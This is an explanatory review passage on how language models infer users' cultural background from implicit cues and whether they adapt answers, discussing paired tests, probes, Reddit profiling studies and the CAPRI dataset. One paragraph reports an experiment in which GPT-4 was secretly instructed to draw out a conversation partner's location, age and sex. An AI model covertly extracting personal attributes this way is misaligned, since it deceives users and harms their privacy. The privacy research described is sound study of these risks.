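# How language models infer a user's cultural background from implicit cues, and what follows

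## What it means to infer a user's culture

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions from people in nearly every country, and many ordinary questions have different right answers in different places. For example, the answer to "What color is a football?" is brown in the United States, where the ball has pointed ends, but usually black and white in Britain, where it is round. People seldom say where they live when they ask such questions, but the spelling "color" suggests an American, and a model that takes the spelling into account can answer "brown". The British spelling, "colour", suggests that the user means the round ball.

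*Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) used this question to introduce the term *implicit personalization*, which means inferring a user's background from how they write and fitting the answer to that background. Both steps are necessary. A model that replies that an American football is brown and a soccer ball is usually black and white has not fitted its answer to a particular background, and the reply works for either reader.

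An *implicit cue* is any feature of a message that suggests the user's cultural background without stating it. Examples include spelling, idioms, currencies, names, institutions and the choice of language. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) implied that a user was French by mentioning the retailer Fnac or a phone number in the format 01 23 45 67 89. An *explicit cue* states the background directly, as in "I am from Brazil".

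*Cultural background* here means the country or cultural group to which a model or researcher assigns the user. A *locale* is a country or region with its own laws, units, currency and conventions. The two are the same for most people, but they differ once someone moves abroad.

When a message contains no cue, the model still has to answer in some currency and system of units. The locale or culture it then assumes is its *default*. Defaults can be inconsistent. Without any cue, the models that Miao and colleagues tested mostly gave measurements in metric units, but when they named a country, they named the United States more often than any other.

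### Recognising, adapting and being right

Suppose a user in Toronto types "What colour is a football?" Canadians write "colour", but they usually use "football" to mean the Canadian game, which uses a brown ball. Several things can go right or wrong here, largely independently of each other.

If a researcher asks the model where the user comes from and it correctly names Canada, that is *recognition*. If the model changes its answer about the ball when the spelling changes, that is *adaptation*. A reply of "black and white" may well be an adaptation to the wrong country, and assigning a user a background that is not theirs is *misidentification*. *Stereotyping* is giving people what is typical of their group whether or not it suits them, and it can happen even when the model recognizes the country correctly. For example, the user in Toronto may have arrived from Lisbon last year and mean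 the round ball.

Researchers also study what happens inside the model between message and answer. As a model processes text, it computes large arrays of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a *linear probe*, to read an attribute such as the user's country from these numbers. A successful probe shows that the information can be recovered from the activations, but not that the model uses it when it writes. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) repeats this caution from earlier work on probing.

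A model might represent a user's cultural background internally, name it on request, and still answer without using it. Jin and colleagues allowed for this in 2024 by distinguishing whether a model *does* personalise from whether it *can*. Miao and colleagues have since found that some models infer the background almost perfectly but often fail to use it in their answers.

### How much a cue is worth

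A single cue rarely settles where someone is from. It makes some backgrounds more likely and others less so, and the natural way to describe this is with probabilities. Miao and colleagues write the ideal behaviour of a model as

P(y|X) = Σ P(y|X,B) P(B|X)

where X is the conversation so far, B is the user's background, y is an answer, and the sum runs over every background the user might have. In words: to find how likely a given answer should be, take each possible background, multiply the probability of that answer for a user with that background by the probability that the user has it, and add up the results.

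The factor P(B|X) corresponds to recognition and P(y|X,B) to adaptation. The formula holds for any set of probabilities, so a model cannot violate it, but it can get either factor wrong. The model may misjudge the background, or it may judge the background well and then give an answer that does not fit it.

The probability of a background given the conversation comes from Bayes's rule. The *prior* is the probability of each background before reading the message, and the *likelihood* is the probability that someone with that background would write what the user wrote. One multiplies the two for each background, then rescales the products to add up to one.

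In this example, whose numbers are all invented, a model considers only three countries. Of its users, 50% are American, 20% British and 30% Indian. A user writes that they will be away for a "fortnight" (two weeks), a word that is common in British and Indian English but rare in American English. Later in the conversation, the user mentions a budget of two "lakh". A lakh is one hundred thousand, which Indians write as 1,00,000.

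| Invented numbers | US | UK | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Likelihood of "fortnight" | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Probability after "fortnight" | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Likelihood of "lakh" | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| Probability after both words | 0.0004 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

"Fortnight" lowers the probability of the United States from one half to about one in twenty. The odds of Britain to India stay at 2 to 3, because in this example British and Indian users write the word equally often. India leads only because it led in the prior, so if the model now quotes prices in rupees, its choice of India over Britain rests entirely on prior assumptions about who its users are.

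How much that remaining doubt matters depends on the question. Suppose the model outputs "brown" for an American with probability 0.95 and for anyone else with probability 0.05. The formula then gives "brown" a probability of 0.5 before the word "fortnight" and about 0.09 after it. The doubt between Britain and India doesn't affect this answer, since both get the round ball. For a question about prices, where each background calls for its own currency, the same evidence leaves 0.57 for rupees, 0.38 for pounds and 0.05 for dollars, so rupees would be only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

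The estimate of 99 percent after "lakh" is less reliable than it looks. The calculation assumes that, within any one country, people who use one of the two words are no more or less likely to use the other. It also leaves out Pakistan, Bangladesh, Nepal and Sri Lanka, where people count in lakhs too, so some of the apparent certainty comes from the short list of countries. And it assumes that the user was using the word rather than asking about it. Someone who asks "What does lakh mean?" has given evidence of not being Indian.

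That last problem is general, and Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) discuss it in *Culture is Not Trivia* using sociolinguistics, the study of language in its social setting. Calling a fizzy drink "pop" rather than "soda" can be a sign that the speaker comes from the American Midwest. But the meaning of a way of speaking also depends on the occasion, which a likelihood attached to the word alone doesn't capture. They cite research on Asian American high-school students who used a "foreign speaker" style to accommodate immigrant parents and, among friends, to mock people.

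Even if a model were certain that a user's background was Indian, it could not assume that the user lives in India. The word "lakh" is good evidence of where a person learned to talk about large numbers, but much weaker evidence of where they live now. An Indian in London and an Indian in Delhi may both write it, but if they ask how to get a deposit back from a landlord, different laws apply. The formula uses a single variable, B, for both cultural background and locale. To tell the two users apart, a model would need to treat these as separate unknowns and look for other cues, such as a rent in pounds or the name of a local council.

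### The paired test

A model's inferences about a user are usually not explicit in its answers, so researchers look for their effects. The standard method is a paired test, in which researchers write two versions of a message with the same meaning but different cues, give both to the model and compare the answers. If only the cue differs, it must be the cause of any difference in the answers.

Jin and colleagues put this into the language of causal inference. In their diagram a message X leads to two things, its meaning S and the background B that the model may infer from it, and each of these can influence the answer Y. Implicit personalization takes place if B has a causal effect on Y, which they define as the existence of two backgrounds b₀ and b₁ for which

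P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁))

The notation "do" means setting a variable from outside while leaving the rest alone, as a doctor running a trial decides who gets the drug. If switching the model's internal representation of the user's background from "American" to "British" changed the distribution of its answers, the model would be personalising.

In 2024 Jin and colleagues judged that finding and setting such a variable inside a model was beyond the research of the time. They proposed an *indirect intervention* instead:

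1. Choose two backgrounds.
2. Take a message typical of one of them.
3. Rewrite it in the style of the other while preserving its meaning.
4. Collect the model's answer to each version.
5. Repeat this for many messages and test whether the paired answers differ by more than chance would allow.

With more than two backgrounds, the test has to be run for every pair, and the significance threshold drops as the number of pairs grows. Ten countries make 45 pairs, which lowers the usual threshold of 0.05 to about 0.001.

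The method depends on rewriting a message without changing its meaning. If the meaning shifts slightly, the answers may differ for that reason, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. The model may also infer a different background from the one the researchers intended, as when "colour" suggests Canada. They argue that such mismatches would make the measured effect too small rather than too large, which seems right if the mismatches blur a real contrast.

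Chance is another difficulty, since a model can give two different answers to the same message. In *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, Bhatt and Diaz (2024) varied the nationality named in a prompt and compared the variation between nationalities with the variation among repeated outputs for one nationality. The variation within a nationality was consistently smaller. A careful paired test needs a control of this kind. Ideally, it also includes a control in which the rewording carries no cultural information, because a change of wording may shift an answer for reasons unrelated to culture.

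*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the paired design to race, gender and age, and adds a neutral version. Each of its 50 scenarios becomes a set of matched five-turn dialogues. In the cued dialogues, every user turn contains exactly one hint, such as a food or a hobby. The neutral dialogues keep the same topic but omit the hints. The neutral version shows which groups' answers depart from those the model gives without hints about the user, whereas comparing two groups shows only that their answers differ.

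### The football experiment

Jin and colleagues tried their method on American and British English, using 1,650 questions that have different answers in the two cultures. Half were opinion questions from an existing collection of international surveys, such as whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. The other half were factual questions from GPT-4, such as what colour a football is or what the national flag is.

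For cues, the researchers collected 203 pairs of words from educational websites, such as "color" and "colour", and "metro" and "tube". GPT-4 added words from one variety of English to each question, and a second version replaced each of those words with its counterpart. Seven models answered both versions: GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2, two of Vicuna, and Alpaca. These models are all several generations old, so the results are not a guide to current systems.

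The researchers gave each pair of answers a similarity score between 0 and 1. For free text, GPT-4 rated the similarity from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the rating. They then counted how many pairs scored below a preset threshold. If the median score equaled the threshold, about half the pairs should fall below it.

In every model, between 67 and 72 percent did. Chance would almost never produce a share that far above half across so many questions, and Jin and colleagues concluded that all seven models personalised their answers. The average similarity was between 0.83 and 0.85, so most of the content of an answer stayed the same when the vocabulary changed.

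The size of the effect is harder to establish. In the conference proceedings, Jin and colleagues reported a mean difference between answers of 0.48 to 0.52 for the same case study, whereas the similarity of 0.84 in the revised version would suggest a difference of about 0.16. The two versions evidently scored the answers differently. The ranking of models is also uncertain. GPT-4 had the largest difference in the proceedings, and Jin and colleagues still describe it in the revised version as showing the strongest effect, but its similarity there of 0.85 ties with Alpaca's as the highest, which would mean the least change.

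A more basic limitation is that the score only compares the two answers with each other, so it can show that they differ but not that the American wording produced the American answer. It also uses a fixed threshold, when a set of culturally neutral rewordings would have been a better baseline. The experiment supports the claim that answers changed when the vocabulary changed, in all seven models. It is plausible that they shifted towards the right culture, but that needs other evidence.

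Jin and colleagues consider this sort of adaptation good for the user, and propose three moral questions for judging less benign cases. They also concede that spelling is a rough guide to culture, since some people write British English while living in an American culture, and others write British or American English but live in neither culture.

### Country as a stand-in for culture

Most research on culture in language models uses an easily recorded proxy for culture. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, surveyed 90 papers and found that 37 used a geographical region, 35 a language and 17 both. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 and found that 36 percent used nationality. In 28 percent of the papers, the researchers complained that their proxy was too coarse to capture variation within a group.

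Researchers still use country as a proxy for culture because surveys and statistics are available by country. *Cultures and Persons*, an article on cross-cultural psychology, attributes the discipline's focus on nations to "purely pragmatic reasons". *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) defends the same choice by citing the available datasets, but concedes that it obscures the diversity within each country.

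Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, argue that country is a good stand-in for culture only if people within a country resemble each other and people in different countries differ. There are reasons to expect both, since schools, media and political institutions have mostly stopped at the border, and so have most people for most of history. But migration and global entertainment blur the differences between countries, and colonial powers drew many borders with little regard for who lived there. The British, for example, created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience.

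Taras and colleagues pooled 558 studies of cultural values and found that about 80 percent of the variation lies within countries. They suggest that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions or social classes. However, all these studies used Geert Hofstede's framework, which measures work-related values by questionnaire and has many critics. Hofstede's own data also give little support to the idea of national culture, since country of residence accounted for only 4.2 percent of the variance in survey responses.

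These results concern values and do not carry over to everything a chatbot might adapt. Governments standardise currencies and legal systems, so the country is nearly all one needs to know for such matters. Miao and colleagues chose to test units of measurement for this reason, but even then they had to leave Britain out of the questions on distance and room size, because the British mix metric and imperial units. Knowing a user's country is therefore much more useful for choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit than for guessing what they think about alcohol.

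Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest that much of the field would do better to aim at *localization*, meaning fitting a particular application to a particular audience, than at cultural competence in general. Developers would then have to say who their users are and which differences matter to them. For a healthcare chatbot, they point out, medical literacy may be a more relevant boundary than nationality.

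In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examine 20 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. They object to treating nation states as cultures and individual annotators as representatives of their cultures. They argue that anthropologists see culture as something people enact and dispute in particular situations rather than a fixed set of traits.

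The objection is fair, but it is hard to build a test around it. A test needs correct answers, and labeling each user with a country provides them. Someone with an Indian childhood and a British passport has no single correct label. Researchers who write the conversations themselves can avoid this problem by inventing users who come from only one place.

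## How accurately models recognise where a user is from

Published accuracy scores vary widely. In some experiments, models name an author's birthplace correctly more than nine times out of ten. In another, a 2026 model guessing users' ethnicity was right less often than a program that gives everyone the same answer. Most of the high scores come from clue-filled texts that researchers selected or wrote for the experiments, while the low scores come from ordinary conversations with chatbots.

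### Clues in a single post

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) shows how a reader could work out where someone lives from a short post. The writer of the post complains about traffic near "the Industrial Area roundabout" and crowds at the Mall before Maghrib, the Muslim sunset prayer. The writer also "paid 28 for karak and snacks" (karak is a strong, milky tea) and remembers watching the opening ceremony of the 2010 Asian Games after school. Makhlouf and colleagues conclude that the writer is in Qatar.

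That seems right, but no single clue is enough. Most countries have roundabouts and malls. Karak and Maghrib together suggest the Gulf. Doha, the capital of Qatar, has a district called the Industrial Area, but Sharjah in the United Arab Emirates has industrial areas too.

The price helps, even though the author doesn't name a currency. Twenty-eight Qatari riyals is about eight US dollars, which is plausible for tea and snacks, whereas 28 Kuwaiti or Bahraini dinars would be more than seventy dollars, so Kuwait and Bahrain are unlikely. The price doesn't help rule out the Emirates or Saudi Arabia, whose currencies are worth almost the same as the Qatari riyal. As with "fortnight" and "lakh", each clue shifts the odds, and the clues together are much stronger evidence than any one alone.

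Guangzhou hosted the 2010 Asian Games, so mentioning them is a clue to the author's age rather than their location. Doha hosted the previous Games in 2006, so a model that merely associated the event with Doha would correctly guess Qatar, but for the wrong reason.

Makhlouf and colleagues also infer from the word "Maghrib" that the author is probably Muslim, and they infer that the author is probably male because they associate buying karak and snacks with men. These inferences are much weaker. Non-Muslims in Doha also know when Maghrib is. Even a correct guess of Qatar is weak evidence of the author's cultural background, because most people who live in Qatar are foreigners. The author could be an Indian who went to school in Doha.

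The way someone writes can reveal as much about where they are from as the places they mention. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in Irish English: "I'm trying to organise me hot press better". A hot press is a heated cupboard for linen, and hardly anyone outside Ireland calls it that. The spelling "organise" makes an American author unlikely but fits Britain, Australia and many other countries. Using "me" for "my" is a grammatical feature of several varieties of English.

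The more strongly a cue indicates where a user is from, the rarer it tends to be. Almost any long message contains a word with a regional spelling, which is a weak cue. Asking about a linen cupboard is a stronger cue, but few users do so.

*Code-switching*, moving between languages within a message, is good evidence of which languages the author speaks. But anyone living in Doha may use a borrowed word like "karak" whatever their first language, so the word is better evidence of where they live now than of where they grew up.

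People are also bad at judging what they reveal. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 people in the United States which snippets of text would let a model infer personal attributes, and the participants did only a little better than chance.

### Reddit authors

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to this ability, but it is now mainly of historical interest because it tested GPT-4 and other models from 2023. The researchers gave models comments by real Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including where each user lived and was born. In their opening example, someone complains of always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 answered Melbourne, where drivers at some junctions turn right from the left-hand lane.

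GPT-4 gave the right location for 86.2 percent of the writers whose location the researchers had labelled, and the right birthplace for 92.7 percent. Larger models did better. Across all eight attributes, the smallest version of Llama 2 scored 51 percent and the largest 66 percent, against 85.5 percent for GPT-4. With three guesses, GPT-4's overall score rose to 95.2 percent. Extra guesses help someone trying to identify a writer, but they are much less useful when a chatbot has to quote a price in one currency.

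Staab and colleagues made the labels behind these scores by reading 520 profiles themselves, which took about 112 hours, and recording whatever attributes they could find. They kept only the labels of which they were at least "quite certain", which left 232 locations and 41 birthplaces. The birthplace score therefore represents 38 correct answers out of 41, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 81 to 97 percent.

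The scores also leave out every author whose background the readers couldn't establish. GPT-4 was right about the location of 200 authors, which is 86 percent of those with a label but only 38 percent of all 520. It may have been right about some of the others too, but there is no way to check. The comments also came only from 381 forums where people were likely to reveal such details.

The readers' judgements served as the correct answers, so a mistake that the model shared with them counted as a success. For example, if both took a long-term visitor to Melbourne for a resident, the model's answer was marked correct.

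Some commenters wrote where they lived, so the study mixes explicit with implicit cues. To separate them, Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool that removed details such as places, organisations, dates and currencies. GPT-4 then located about 55 percent of the labelled commenters correctly, down from about 86 percent, so direct references to places evidently accounted for a good part of the original score. The remaining text included regional slang and names that the tool had missed.

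It is hard to say how much models have improved on real authors since then. *SPARC* (2026) explains that Staab and colleagues never released their Reddit data because the profiles were sensitive. Many later researchers have instead used SynthPAI, a collection of more than 7,800 comments written by language models playing invented people.

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using GPT-4o to profile the writers in SynthPAI, including the method of Staab and colleagues. Accuracy was very high, at 92 to 100 percent for birthplace and about 94 percent for location. But Khan and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if it gave the right larger area, such as the country instead of the city. That is sensible if only the country matters, but it makes the scores hard to compare with those of 2023.

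A more serious problem is that one language model wrote the clues that another found. A model playing someone born in Melbourne may well mention trams and hook turns more often than a real person from Melbourne would. Khan and colleagues also tested their methods on real Reddit histories, but only for age and sex, so the near-perfect scores for birthplace apply only to simulated people.

Makhlouf and colleagues compared ten models, from Llama 2 to Gemma 4, on another synthetic set of 525 examples, which Staab and colleagues had released in place of the real profiles. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same family, but size did not reliably predict performance across families. For example, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 did better than a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3.

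### Telling varieties of English apart

In all these studies, a model can succeed by recognising a place name or a local custom. Oh and colleagues wanted to know how well models do from the language alone. They generated conversations in American English, each built around a word or spelling that differs between countries, and had language models rewrite them in eight other varieties: Australian, British, Canadian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish. Native speakers, many of them linguists, decided which changes were authentic. Each conversation kept the same subject in every version, although the rewriting also converted units of measurement.

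Seventeen models then read conversations of one, two, four or eight turns and chose among the nine varieties. The best, including Claude Opus 4.1, were right about 70 percent of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B was right about 32 percent of the time. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

A program that always answers "British", one of nine options, would score 37 percent on the shortest conversations and 26 percent on the longest. These scores are higher than one in nine because Oh and colleagues accepted any variety that fitted, and a short conversation often contains nothing that distinguishes, say, British from Australian English. On the conversations with the most regional grammar, every model with fewer than 8 billion parameters scored below this program.

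Models tended to mistake Canadian and Philippine English for American English, and Irish, Scottish and Indian English for British English. Canadian English was especially hard to recognise. Claude Opus 4.1 identified it correctly 33 percent of the time and labelled it American 31 percent of the time. The largest Qwen3 model labelled it American 69 percent of the time.

A model can mistake a Canadian for an American because Canadians combine British spellings such as "colour" with American ones such as "organize", and the model has to notice both. The harm depends on the question. The mistake doesn't matter when a user in Toronto asks about the colour of a football, which is brown in both countries, but it does when they ask about the weather and get an answer in Fahrenheit.

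The test was easier than a real chat in some ways, because each conversation was designed to contain at least one distinctive feature and the assistant replied in the same variety as the user, which roughly doubled the evidence. But Oh and colleagues also made it harder by deliberately leaving out mentions of places and currencies, which are often the best clues.

Low scores might mean that the conversations contained too little information, or that the models failed to use it. After Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on similar conversations, its accuracy on single-turn conversations rose from around 30 to around 90 percent. The conversations therefore contained most of the information the model needed, at least when they were generated by the same procedure as the training data.

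Results were less clear-cut on real language. Oh and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on the International Corpus of English, a collection of speech and writing from many countries. They used transcribed conversations from five countries and personal letters from the United States. They removed texts with obvious local references, such as "Sydney" or "naira" (the Nigerian currency), and texts with no regional features at all. Accuracy averaged 38.9 percent before training and 58.3 percent after it.

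Even the trained model was wrong about two times in five, but many of its mistakes were reasonable. It labelled 49 percent of the Australian texts as British and often mistook Irish speakers who said "wee" for Scots, who also say it. When Oh and colleagues removed the British, Canadian and Scottish options, which were never correct, the average rose to 72.7 percent. Some texts don't contain enough information to tell similar varieties of English apart, however good the model is.

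### Ordinary conversations

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) tested what models can infer from real conversations. They used two collections in which participants had reported their own background, so the correct answers did not have to be guessed from the text.

The first dataset, PRISM, contains 8,011 conversations in English that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. In 3,113 of them, participants could talk about anything. In the rest, they were asked to discuss their values or something controversial. The second, the Community Alignment Dataset, supplied 26,521 conversations in English with participants in India and the United States. About three quarters of these began with one of 560 ready-made opening messages.

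Neplenbroek and colleagues gave PRISM conversations to Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model released in 2026, and asked it to choose one option for each of seven user attributes. It answered for 7,481 conversations and refused the others, most of which concerned controversial subjects. The scores below are micro-averaged F1, shown as percentages. This measure equals accuracy when each user gets exactly one label.

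| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always the largest group | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 | 50.0 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 | 33.3 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 | 25.0 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 | 25.0 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 | 33.3 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 | 25.0 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 | 33.3 |

The middle column of scores is the *majority baseline*, the accuracy of a program that ignores the conversation and gives every user the most common label. Kimi's 68.4 percent for ethnicity is a poor result, even though random guessing would score only 25 percent. Almost three quarters of the users belonged to one group, so giving everyone that label would have been more accurate. Kimi beat the majority baseline only for gender and English proficiency (whether the user was a native speaker).

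A model can score below the majority baseline and still have learned something from the text. Suppose that 73 of 100 users are white, and that a model labels 80 users as white and 20 as members of other groups. It is right about 8 of those 20, and the other 12 are white. Its accuracy is 69 percent, four points below what it would get by labelling everyone white. Yet 40 percent of the users it labels as non-white are in fact not white, compared with 27 percent of all users. Its accuracy is below the baseline because it labels some users as non-white on evidence too weak to outweigh the prior.

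The baseline also has an unfair advantage, because using it requires knowing which group is largest, and Kimi wasn't given this information. Kimi still leaned heavily towards a few common labels. It often described users as young, male and white, and it never guessed that someone was 55 or older.

To save computation, Neplenbroek and colleagues switched off Kimi's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. This may have lowered its scores, since Oh and colleagues found that such reasoning consistently improved models' recognition of English varieties. However, reasoning can't supply clues that are missing from a conversation.

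A model may also represent more about a user than its answers show, so the researchers trained linear probes on the activations of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested each probe on people whose conversations were not in its training data. They measured success by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each group equal weight regardless of size. In the later layers, the probes generally beat both random guessing and always choosing the largest group, but not by much. The best reached about 0.4 at distinguishing all the groups. With only two groups of equal size, where guessing gives about 0.5, the best reached about 0.7. English proficiency was again the easiest attribute to predict. Probes on conversations invented by researchers do considerably better.

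The attributes in the table do not include country. PRISM records where participants were born and where they live, but the prompt for Kimi did not cover either. The probes covered both. Neplenbroek and colleagues compared two equal groups, people from Europe and people from the Americas, and no probe of this kind scored above about 0.7. This is the study's most direct evidence about cultural background, but it is rather crude because it groups Finns with Portuguese and Canadians with Brazilians. The Community Alignment Dataset, which has participants in just two countries, would have allowed a cleaner test, but the researchers did not analyse country there.

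The study shows that a capable model often fails to identify a user's ethnicity or religion from one conversation. It doesn't show how often such a model would name the right country.

### What people talk about

Neplenbroek and colleagues also examined whether a user's background affects the advice models give. They followed each conversation with a question about salary, government benefits, health, law or politics, using 50 questions from each area. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B generated the answers.

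The answers differed most between groups defined by religion, ethnicity, and region of birth or residence, but the differences were small. Where they were statistically significant, the gap in recommended salary between the two most distant groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. In the other areas, the most distant groups received different answers to at most 2.5 of the 50 questions. But the salary a model recommended could differ by as much as $20,000 between single conversations.

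To investigate the larger differences, the researchers fitted regression models that predicted the advice from many features at once, including the users' backgrounds, emotions and politeness, the readability of the text and the topic. Topic was usually the best predictor. The language models recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower salaries after conversations about job hunting or a tight budget.

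Gemma's salary recommendations for two users differed by 1,494 dollars on average when the users belonged to the same group and discussed the same topic. The average difference was 1,508 dollars when only their groups differed and 1,678 dollars when only their topics differed. A change of group therefore added about 14 dollars and a change of topic about 180, both small compared with the 1,494-dollar difference between users who shared a group and a topic.

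Topics can still produce differences between groups, because people from different places talk about different things. Participants in Europe and the Americas discussed animals and pets more often than others did. Conversations about pets made the models more likely to recommend seeing a doctor, for no obvious reason, and users in Europe and the Americas received that advice more often. Jin and colleagues treat topic as part of a message's meaning, so by their definition an effect of topic is not implicit personalization. A researcher who saw only the regional difference, however, might conclude that the models had inferred where people lived. This is a good reason to prefer paired tests, which hold the meaning fixed, to comparisons between real groups of users.

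The evidence for topics as proxies has limits. Adding topic to the regression reduced the influence of the background features by only about 14 percent on average, so most of the small group differences remain unexplained. Topic dominated most clearly in the Community Alignment Dataset, where the researchers could use the ready-made openings as very precise topic labels. PRISM's topic labels are much coarser, and in that dataset other features mattered more than topic for Qwen's advice on salaries and politics.

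### Why the results disagree

A Reddit profile gives a model many more chances to find a clue than a single chat does. Khan and colleagues used a method that traces each guess back to particular posts. On real Reddit histories, a guess typically relied on about 3 percent of an author's comments, or roughly 13 in an average history of 450. If each message in a chat independently had the same 3 percent chance of containing a useful clue, a conversation with five user messages would contain at least one only about 14 percent of the time. This estimate is rough because Khan and colleagues were measuring evidence of age and sex, and other posts may have contained clues that their method didn't need. But it suggests that most short chats would reveal very little.

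A chatbot can guess a user's location more accurately by asking questions. Staab and colleagues simulated this by secretly instructing GPT-4 to find out where its conversation partner lived, along with the partner's age and sex. The partner was another copy of GPT-4, which played an invented person and was told not to reveal these details. Over 224 conversations, the first model got the location right 60.3 percent of the time.

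The two kinds of study also score models on different groups of people. Staab and colleagues scored GPT-4 only on authors whom a human reader had already placed with some confidence. Neplenbroek and colleagues scored Kimi on nearly everyone who had reported the attribute, including those who gave no hint of it. If they had kept only the conversations in which a person could tell the user's religion, Kimi's score would surely have been much higher. Miao and colleagues found almost perfect recognition in some models because they had planted cultural cues in every test conversation. When every test case contains a clue, the score measures how well a model uses clues, but not how often users provide them.

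Some attributes show in almost everything a person writes, while others show only when the subject comes up. One PRISM participant asked how to open a portal to another dimension, and then wrote "you understand what is quantum physic". A reader can tell that this person is probably not a native English speaker, but nothing in either message suggests their religion, and very little suggests their country. This fits Kimi's scores, which were good for English proficiency but not for religion.

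Country of origin probably lies somewhere in between. Spelling and grammar offer steady but weak evidence, which often narrows the possibilities to a group such as Britain, Ireland and Australia. If the user also mentions a price or a place name, that can identify the country. Recognition is therefore likely to be good when users ask about rent or schools and poor when they ask about quantum physics, although Neplenbroek and colleagues did not break down Kimi's accuracy by topic.

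The gap between the two settings may also narrow as chatbots store more information about their users. Neplenbroek and colleagues gave their models one conversation at a time, but *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants that store a user's preferences, background and activities from earlier conversations and connected applications. After a few months, such a record could resemble a Reddit history more than a single chat, and it would probably include even a clue that appears in only one message out of thirty.

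## Recognising a background without using it

Inferring that a user is French helps that user only if the chatbot adapts its answer, for example by using euros or degrees Celsius. There is evidence that models often make the inference but don't adapt the answer. It comes from CAPRI (Cultural and Pragmatic Response Inference), a dataset that Miao and colleagues published in June 2026.

CAPRI consists of 4,992 conversations in English between a user and a chatbot, each ending with a question about a picture. The users come from Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In 3,672 conversations, the question is about a temperature, a distance, a speed, the size of a room or a price, which all have a correct unit or currency in each country. The other 1,320 involve vague words such as "evening" and "some", which have no official meaning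 anywhere.

### One conversation in six versions

Suppose the picture shows a thermometer at 40 °C, which is 104 °F. The user mentions having bought it at Fnac, later gives a phone number in the French format, and then asks what the temperature is. The correct answer is in Celsius. In the Indian version of such a conversation the shop might be Flipkart, and in the South Korean version Coupang, while everything else stays the same. Each conversation also comes in six versions that differ in how much they reveal:

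| Version | What comes before the question |
|---|---|
| Null | Nothing |
| Neutral | The whole conversation, with "an online platform" instead of Fnac |
| One cue | The conversation up to the first cue |
| Two cues | The conversation up to the second cue |
| Full implicit | The whole conversation, with both cues |
| Explicit | The neutral conversation plus "I am from France" |

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the conversations with two empty slots, then filled them for each country. The cues include first names, newspapers, postcodes, date formats and mains voltages. Some cues directly indicate which units to use. In a conversation about the distance between two cats, the French user says it feels like 25 °C outside, so a model could choose metres without inferring where the user is from.

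The models did two tasks, each with its own prompt. For recognition, they read the conversation and named the user's country. For adaptation, they looked at the picture and replied as the chatbot with one number and one unit. Only the unit counted towards the score, so a model that misread the thermometer as 10 °C still got the mark for using Celsius.

To check that the cues worked, the researchers recruited people who had lived in each country for at least five of the past fifteen years and had them answer as the chatbot. Participants chose the right unit in 91 percent of 737 conversations with users from their own country. But a French participant could answer in Celsius out of habit, without noticing the cues, so the researchers mixed in conversations with American users. Participants got 75 percent of those right. The Israeli group was right in 97 percent of the Israeli conversations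 but only one of the ten American ones, which suggests that they were answering out of habit.

These figures also exclude participants who got most of their answers wrong, so they are too high to compare fairly with the models' scores. They still show that people familiar with a country can usually tell what the cues are meant to suggest.

### The gap

Without cues, the models almost never named the right country. One cue raised recognition to about 80 percent, and two made it almost perfect. The models chose the right unit 30 to 60 percent of the time without cues, because a model can pick the right unit without knowing anything about the user. But unit choice improved much more slowly, and after two cues it was still less accurate than country recognition. When users said where they were from, this gap narrowed for every family of models except Llama. Llama 3.2 often chose the wrong unit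 even when told the country.

The explicit version makes the other families' results more puzzling. In it, Qwen, Gemma and Gemini can usually infer "Celsius" from "France", and the recognition task shows that they can infer "France" from "Fnac". A model that combined the two steps would do about as well with two good cues as with "I am from France", but these models did worse.

The average scores are hard to interpret because most of the ten countries use the same units. Based on the number of conversations for each country and subject, a model that ignored the user and always answered in metric units and dollars would be right in about 74 percent of the 3,672 conversations. (The models began well below 74 percent, so they evidently didn't follow this rule consistently.) Such a model would be wrong in the other 942, of which 567 are about prices outside the United States. Prices are the clearest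 test of adaptation in CAPRI because the ten countries have ten different currencies, so no single currency can be right more than a tenth of the time.

### Naming the country first

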